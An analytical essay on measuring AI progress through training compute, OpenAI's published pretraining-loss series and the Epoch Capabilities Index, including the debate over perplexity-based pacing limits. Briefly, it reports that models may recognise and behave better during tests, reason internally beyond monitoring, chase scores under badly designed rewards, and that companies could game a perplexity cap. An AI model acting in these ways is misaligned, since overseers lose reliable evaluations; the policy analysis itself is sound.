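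With the correction, the choice of rate matters much less. The highest estimate of the algorithmic gain is more than 50 times the lowest, but GPT-5 comes out at 0.4 to 0.6 of a generation whichever estimate a forecaster uses. If GPT-5 had also used ten times the raw compute of GPT-4, which is probably an overestimate, the result would be 0.7 or 0.8.

This only works if efficiency improved at the same rate in both periods. The 3x estimate comes from models up to 2023 and the 16x estimate from models since then. Applying each estimate to its own period gives 0.9 of a generation for GPT-5, even with no extra compute. But a large part of that apparent acceleration could come from the change in method.

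### How the rule broke down

GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, was the last model to follow the rule. It was difficult to build. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in the talk Lockwood transcribed that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to spread the training across several.

GPT-4.5's extra compute seems to have improved it about as much as expected. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or slightly above that trend. But other methods had become better value for money. GPT-4.5 cost 10 to 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller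 model from Anthropic.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and relied on post-training instead. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute at the time helped a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Post-training was only about 1 percent of the total, so tripling it added about 2 percent to the cost of a training run, while tripling pretraining would nearly have tripled the cost. OpenAI could in principle have done the same post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, under pressure from competitors and from customers waiting for GPT-5.

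Scaling up post-training can't stay cheap for long. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and each further increase would be expensive. Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast more training compute for GPT-6, though it doubted that the growth would last long.

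Training compute also covers a shrinking share of the resources used to develop a model. It leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final training run. When a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

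Training compute also leaves out the compute used for answering, so it is the same for GPT-5 at minimal and high effort, even though high effort uses 23 times as many tokens. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex in which 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace 1 OOM of training. At that rate, the 23-fold difference in tokens (1.4 OOMs) would be worth about 14 times the training compute, which is more than half of a hundredfold generation in OOMs. The rate for language models is surely different.

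### How the forecast stands in late 2026

Outsiders now know too little about the leading models to check the compute part of Aschenbrenner's forecast properly. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a range almost half a generation wide, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, so nobody can use it to test whether compute predicts those scores. There appears to be no reliable public estimate for the 2026 flagships, including GPT-6 Astra.

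Aschenbrenner's forecasts had a mixed record up to September 2025. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing 5x a year, faster than he expected. But Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas his expected growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about 18 times. If anything, his estimate of algorithmic progress now looks low.

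His more specific predictions did better. When the best model scored about 60 percent on GPQA and experts about 80, he expected models to beat the benchmark within a generation or two. GPT-5 later passed the experts' figure on the Diamond set. He also suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their work and think for much longer. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which did this. His main prediction, that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, isn't due yet.

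The missing figures matter most for the total. Aschenbrenner's rate of one OOM a year implies 3.5 OOMs between GPT-4 and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If Astra used ten times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the level of GPT-4.5, algorithmic gains of 3x a year would bring the total to 2.7 OOMs, well behind schedule. Gains of 10x a year would bring it to 4.5 OOMs, nearly completing the jump he forecast for the end of 2027.

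## Measuring a generation by prediction error

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much effective compute went into GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI can measure the result by the model's average error in predicting the next token. AI companies have long tracked this error but mostly kept it secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published it for its models since GPT-3.5. Forecasters can use these figures to compare generations of pretraining without guessing about chips or algorithms, though it is harder to decide how much a given fall in the error is worth.

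### Loss, log-perplexity and perplexity

If a model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain of the right token and large if it thought the token unlikely. The average over a text of n tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

L is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy call perplexity the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. People often say "perplexity" when they mean its logarithm. OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities, and lower is better.

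Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.2. The three losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61. Their mean, the log-perplexity, is 0.80, which gives a perplexity of 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If the first probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-perplexity falls to 0.77, although the model already favoured that token. Part of a fall in loss can therefore come from greater confidence about easy tokens.

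Prediction error also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that uses the model's predictions to store a text needs about −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the text in the example takes about 1.2 bits per token. This is why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor.

### Scaling laws and the floor

Loss is popular with researchers because it falls predictably as they scale up. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power of training compute C, roughly C^−0.05, when developers use the compute efficiently. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about a fifth. The formula lets loss keep falling toward zero, though the paper notes that the trend must level off eventually.

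Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put a limit into the equation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla finding:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. E stays fixed because even an ideal model can't predict text perfectly, such as the name a programmer will choose for a variable. E is called the irreducible loss, or floor, and any loss above it is reducible. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 for their web text, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

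The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, lowers it to 1.75. The first step reduces the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, but each removes about half of the remaining reducible loss.

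This suggests measuring generations by halvings of the reducible error. If a generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, it should produce roughly one halving, however many points that is. A forecaster who counts this way has to know how much of the error is irreducible.

### OpenAI's published series

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* came with a plot of the prediction error of OpenAI's models. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The plot covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one that OpenAI had not released by November, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

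The table lists the values Pachocki states in his text and the ability he connects to each. The three-decimal values come from a reply by Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The third column is e^−L, the typical probability the model gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability, according to Pachocki |
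|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive use of written-out reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | |
| Unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further "transformative capabilities" |

The series leaves out GPT-3, so it doesn't cover the usual reference jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Pachocki explains that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The nearest substitute is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered log-perplexity by about 0.08. By that measure, o3 is about a tenth of a step beyond GPT-4, GPT-4.5 is a little under half a step, and the model at 0.76 is nearly two steps.

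Pachocki's main evidence that low loss matters comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another in a Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He also attributes new cybersecurity abilities to models with a loss below 0.8.

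He accepts that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The link between loss and abilities is also hard to test, because post-training and tools were improving while the loss fell. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt the account of the mathematics but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything in AI improves over time. OpenAI could partly answer him by giving an older base model the same post-training as a newer one and testing both on the same problems. Without such a comparison, the 0.68 to 0.70 window is Pachocki's educated guess about where to expect surprises.

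### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 the loss hardly moved

On OpenAI's plot, GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4, which is almost three years older, even though those years were among the most productive in the field as measured by test results.

The loss doesn't reflect gains from post-training because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki concedes that written-out reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, which would make sense if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one.

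Loss and capability scores can rank models in opposite orders. Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. The mismatch is milder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost identical losses while their scores rise by 10 points in total.

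OpenAI's products became much more capable between GPT-4 and late 2025, but its pretraining barely advanced, except with GPT-4.5. A forecaster who counted generations by loss alone would therefore have concluded that the company had made little progress.

### The sharp fall in 2026

In 2026 the relationship reversed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, excluding the unreleased model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, a developer starting at a log-perplexity of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window in five or six months.

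Pachocki attributes most of the drop to long-term investments in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud in roughly those terms around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve.

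The average rate over the whole period fits this explanation reasonably well. Log-perplexity fell from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 or lower by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the slow rate but only about a quarter of the fast one. A delay followed by catching up would produce this pattern even if the underlying research had advanced steadily. A real acceleration that began in 2026 would also produce it, and nine months of data are too few to tell which happened.

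Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss, according to 机器之心, and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index. Scaling problems specific to OpenAI wouldn't explain a drop in loss at Anthropic.

Compute doesn't seem to explain it fully either. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same week that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is about five times the middle estimate for GPT-4, or a third of a hundredfold generation on a log scale. He was describing released models, so the November model may have used more. If it didn't, better data and algorithms probably account for most of the progress.

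Broad capability indices did not bend in the same way. METR researchers proposed a reason in a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while the tasks behind an index reward a long and productive answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis and gave the note less review than its usual reports. A simpler possibility is that post-training drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining contributed a larger share in 2026, so total progress changed less than either component.

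### How large is a fall of 0.15?

The loss fell by about 17 percent from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, which looks modest. The fall is larger as a share of the reducible error, but how much larger depends on the floor, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69 can't be used instead, because their text and tokens were different and GPT-3.5's loss was already far below it.

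The share can be calculated for any assumed floor:

share removed = (old loss − new loss) ÷ (old loss − floor)

A generation here is one halving of the reducible error, about what Hoffmann and colleagues' equation predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Assuming errors of 0.913 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for the later model, which match Pachocki's rounded figures, the reducible error falls from 0.413 to 0.261, or 37 percent, with a floor of 0.5. With a floor of 0.6, it falls from 0.313 to 0.161, or 49 percent. The table adds two more floors and the next step to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window.

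| Assumed floor | Removed, 0.913 to 0.761 | Generations | Removed, 0.761 to 0.69 | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.3 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.7 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 49% | 1.0 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 58% | 1.2 | 64% | 1.5 |

The same fall is a third of a generation or more than a whole one, depending on the floor, which nobody has measured. In points, the step to 0.69 is less than half the previous one. Measured relative to a floor of 0.6, the two steps are nearly equal, and with a floor of 0.65, the step to 0.69 is larger. Pachocki similarly argues that as models approach the floor, progress on the plot will appear to slow while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence.

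The first row assumes code has no unpredictable content and is included only for contrast, since such code wouldn't be worth writing. OpenAI could narrow the range by training a series of small and medium models with one recipe and fitting the scaling equation to their losses on the same code. The estimate would still be an extrapolation, and it would apply only to that dataset. Counting generations by halvings of the reducible error is a way to convert loss into compute, so it has the same weakness as counting them by inputs, and halving the error isn't the same as doubling ability.

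### Could the measurement be misleading?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A small test set measures the differences between models' losses more reliably than the losses themselves, because every model predicts the same tokens and an unusually difficult file raises all of their losses together. Unrepresentative text is a more serious risk than a small sample. A newer model might have trained on code that closely resembles the snapshot, such as later versions of the same files. Its loss would then fall faster than its general ability to predict text improved. There is no public evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's training data.

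Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are a more concrete source of error. OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 860 on the same 4,000-byte file, which one tokenizer splits into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950. The first model's loss per token, or log-perplexity, is 0.86 and the second's is 0.905.

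A 5 percent difference in token count thus produces a gap larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Some readers of the plot suspect that OpenAI didn't correct for the change in tokenizer. If they are right and the new tokens are longer on OpenAI's code, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides some progress. The fall in 2026 would be unaffected as long as OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer.

The standard remedy is to report bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

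bits per byte = log-perplexity × (tokens ÷ bytes) ÷ ln 2

Both models in the example then score 0.31. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using this measure to compare models from different companies when he published a result for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had tested the model on OpenAI's code and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman placed in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two models' log-perplexities are directly comparable.

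Microsoft's result is the only public comparison between companies on this dataset. It is also mild evidence that OpenAI's result is not just an artefact of its own training data, though the two companies work closely together and Microsoft had access to the test set. Taylor and McCoy built a benchmark that adjusts perplexity for the tokenizer, and found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters. Researchers can make such comparisons with open models, but they depend on the developers for closed ones.

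Results in bits per byte still depend on the choice of dataset. A model trained mostly on code will do well on code, and few companies would give a competitor their private codebase to test on. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that the OpenAI and Anthropic curves come from different data and use different units, so only their shapes are comparable. The shape of Anthropic's curve, which drops late, is a better answer to Ord than anything OpenAI could say about its own test set.

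### The proposal for perplexity limits

OpenAI published the series mainly to support Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's behaviour by reading its written-out reasoning. He expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them.

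OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in its 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed shared standards with successive capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations, and said the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability. It did not give a number for that threshold.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to limiting models by loss alone. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable at the same loss, so a loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or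 pursue the wrong goals.

IT之家 reports that he supports this with Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which improve from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. The scores are weak evidence, as he partly admits, because models that recognise a test may behave better during it. He also concedes to OpenAI that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

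The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal in which companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could evade this limit. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its measured perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token, might leave doubt about what counts as cheating.

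Their larger concern is overhang, progress that companies hold in reserve. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in frontier models. If the cap ended or a company broke it, development could quickly return to roughly its old path. They also think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives more time and a first standard could be amended, but they would prefer one that also limited algorithmic progress.

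Kaplan's argument is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI proposes to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan's alternatives would cover much of what loss misses. They include capability benchmarks run after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Unlike the results of those tests, loss is available during pretraining, before anyone has drawn out the abilities that the tests measure.

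The companies would still have to choose a number. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code can't be converted to a limit on Anthropic's data until someone tests both companies' models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a dataset fairly easily. The unknown floor is a harder problem, because if the companies lower the limit by the same amount of loss each time, each step could allow a larger jump in capability than the last.

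## Measuring a generation by combined benchmark scores

Unlike prediction error, benchmark scores reflect what post-training adds, because testers run benchmarks on the finished model. But a single benchmark rarely stays useful for longer than a generation, so putting GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale requires combining many of them. The best-known combined scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 0.7 times the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took OpenAI less than half as long.

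### Why one benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark compares two models well only if both get some questions right and some wrong. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. It notes that MMLU and HumanEval were saturated before GPT-5 came out, with o3 scoring 93 percent on MMLU and o4-mini scoring 99 percent on HumanEval. When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one. But scores on the two tests aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, so no trend line can run through both.

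The mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated within 14 months of its launch. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 percent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75 percent and Fable 5 reached 88. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI rounded to 98, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

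Epoch AI had corrected the test in the meantime and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last figures aren't strictly comparable. But faulty problems alone can't explain a score as low as 5 percent, so most of the rise must be real. The test was too hard to distinguish the models of 2023 from one another and is now too easy to measure the jump from Astra to its successor.

A simple average of several benchmarks has the same weakness, because it changes whenever someone replaces an exhausted test. GPT-5 scored 68 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September 2026, although Artificial Analysis (2026) called this its highest result yet. About a week later the company released a new edition of the index, and Fable 5.1's score fell to 53. Both drops happened because the company changed the mix of tests, not because Fable 5.1 was weaker than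 GPT-5 or had become weaker.

### How to put different tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues adapted a method called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On a test with a steep slope, scores shoot up as models pass that level, while on a test with a shallow slope they rise gradually. To work back from a score to a capability, rearrange the formula:

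α(C − D) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It is 0 for a score of 50 percent, about 2 for 88 percent and about 4 for 98 percent.

Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | 1% |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | 98% | 50% |

Neither test reliably measures the distance between the old model and the new one. The old model's 1 percent on the hard test could be a lucky guess, and the new model's missing 2 percent on the easy test could be a faulty question. But the middle model has informative scores on both tests, so it can link them:

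1. On the easy test, the log-odds are −1 for the old model and 2 for the middle one, so the middle model is 3 units more capable.
2. On the hard test, the log-odds are −2 for the middle model and 0 for the new one, so the new model is another 2 units more capable.
3. The new model is therefore 5 units above the old one, and the later step was two-thirds the size of the earlier one.

The middle model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 units more difficult than the easy one.

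The example assumes the slopes are known. If the hard test's slope were really 2, the new model would be only 1 unit ahead of the middle one. To estimate the slope, researchers need at least two models with informative scores on both tests. They can then check whether a pair of these models is further apart in log-odds on one test than on the other.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted the values until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in capability comes from the test results alone.

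### What a point means

Test scores determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two values to set the scale, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI, the regularly updated version of the same approach, instead fixes the scores of two models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the example above, setting the middle model to 130 and the new one to 150 would make each unit worth 10 points and put the old model at 100.

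One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The scale has no maximum and no natural zero, so only differences between scores, and ratios of those differences, are meaningful. Calling GPT-5 "15 percent better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes no sense, because that figure is a ratio of the scores themselves.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, this means that a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, wherever the gain starts. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles (slope 0.21), and about 2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks (slope 0.08).

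This equality follows from the choice of curve and isn't a discovery about intelligence. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, on which equal gains in capability add the same number of percentage points. It fitted the data about as well. Equal gains on the index may also differ in usefulness or economic value.

### GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on the index

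In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, so its score of 167 comes from a later edition of the index, on Epoch AI's page for the model. The table below also divides the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at GPT-4o, which scores 128.8.

| Step | Gain in points | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 | 29 months | 10 |
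| of which GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3 | 14 months | 2 |
| of which GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 21 | 15 months | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 17 | 13 months | 16 |

If GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation, Astra is 0.7 of a generation beyond GPT-5. The smaller jump came at the faster rate.

That conclusion is fairly robust to the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so the earlier jump could be from 20 to 29 points, or 8 to 12 points a year. Even at 12 points a year, OpenAI would have reached only 163 by September 2026. Epoch AI's intervals for other leading 2026 models extend about three points in each direction, and lowering Astra's score by that much would still leave it slightly above 163.

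It is much more sensitive to the choice of starting point. Almost all of the earlier generation's gain came after GPT-4o, at 17 points a year, and OpenAI's later progress to Astra was no faster. The pace therefore rose by about 60 percent if the earlier generation is measured from GPT-4, but did not change if it is measured from GPT-4o. The 3-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

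The same models show that percentage points can mislead. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table gives the scores the formula predicts for models at each level of the index, not the models' actual results.

| Benchmark | At 126 (GPT-4) | At 150 (GPT-5) | At 167 (Astra) | Later gain ÷ earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 2% | 72% | 99% | 0.4 |
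| WeirdML | 18% | 59% | 85% | 0.6 |
| ECI points | 126 | 150 | 167 | 0.7 |

On ARC-AGI alone, the step to Astra looks less than half as large as the one before. A model's score on that test rises from 20 to 80 percent over 13 index points, so a 17-point jump exceeds the test's useful range. The same rise on WeirdML takes 35 points, and the ratio between the two steps on that test is closer to the ratio on the index.

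### Does the index agree with other yardsticks?

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. At that rate, the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be nearly five doublings, or a 27-fold increase, close to the 25-fold increase in METR's own estimates. The agreement is reassuring but not an independent test, because the 5-point rule comes from much the same models.

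The two measures differ on whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger advance over its predecessor. The ECI starts in 2023 and leaves out GPT-3, but Ho and colleagues ran a version of their analysis that included older models. In that version, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 of their units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0. On METR's estimates, the step to GPT-5 was slightly smaller than the step to GPT-4.

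The GPT-3 figure is probably the weak part. Ho and colleagues used text-davinci-001, a version that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the measured jump leaves out some of the gain over the original GPT-3. They also had only a handful of models from before 2023 and call the early estimates especially unreliable. They have too little data to settle whether New Scientist was right about the two leaps.

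### How much do the old and new tests overlap?

The index depends on models like the middle one in the example, which have informative scores on both easier and harder tests. In Ho and colleagues' data, only about a fifth of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current ECI is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, so perfect scores don't count toward the four.

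The links are weakest at the two ends of the scale. GPT-5.1 is close to the GPT-5 anchor, and its 90 percent interval is only about 2 points wide. The interval is 9 points wide for GPT-4 and nearly 18 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023. GPT-5 has no interval only because Epoch AI fixed its score. If the tests overrated GPT-5, the jump to it would be too large and the jump from it too small. The published intervals would show this only as uncertainty about the other models.

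When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, researchers can tell that it is very hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate improves only once some models begin to do well, and the combined scores of the latest models can change as a result.

The mix of tests also affects the measured rate of progress. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times. The yearly rate of progress at the frontier had a median of 0.54 units, with 95 percent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Another reasonable selection of tests could therefore change a measured rate by about a fifth, which is much less than the difference between 10 and 16 points a year. But removing tests at random can't reveal a bias that they all share, and Ho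 and colleagues say their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

### Scores change between editions

Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September table, their scores are 162.5 and 161.7. The gap between them stayed at about a point, but both rose relative to GPT-5. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 grew from 11 points to 12.5, although neither model had changed.

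The difference is larger for GPT-4. Epoch AI's reference page for the March 2023 model gives 122, while the September table gives 126. With the lower score, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 28 points instead of 24, which reduces Astra's step from 0.7 of a generation to 0.6.

Astra's score from the later edition is still usable because these shifts are small and GPT-5 stays at 150 in both editions. A shift of a point and a half would change Astra's jump by less than 10%. But a forecaster comparing models only a few points apart should take both scores from the same edition and note its date. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two anchor models, and a new pair would change the size of a point.

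The set of tests is also changing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, including EBR-bench, which Epoch AI introduced in July 2026 to test whether models learn from experience. Models play a complex board game in the test, and they did poorly on it, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Additions like this keep the index from saturating, but they also gradually change the kind of capability it measures.

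### Faulty, leaked and overtrained tests

Flaws in individual benchmarks carry over into a combined score. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. Earlier that year, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

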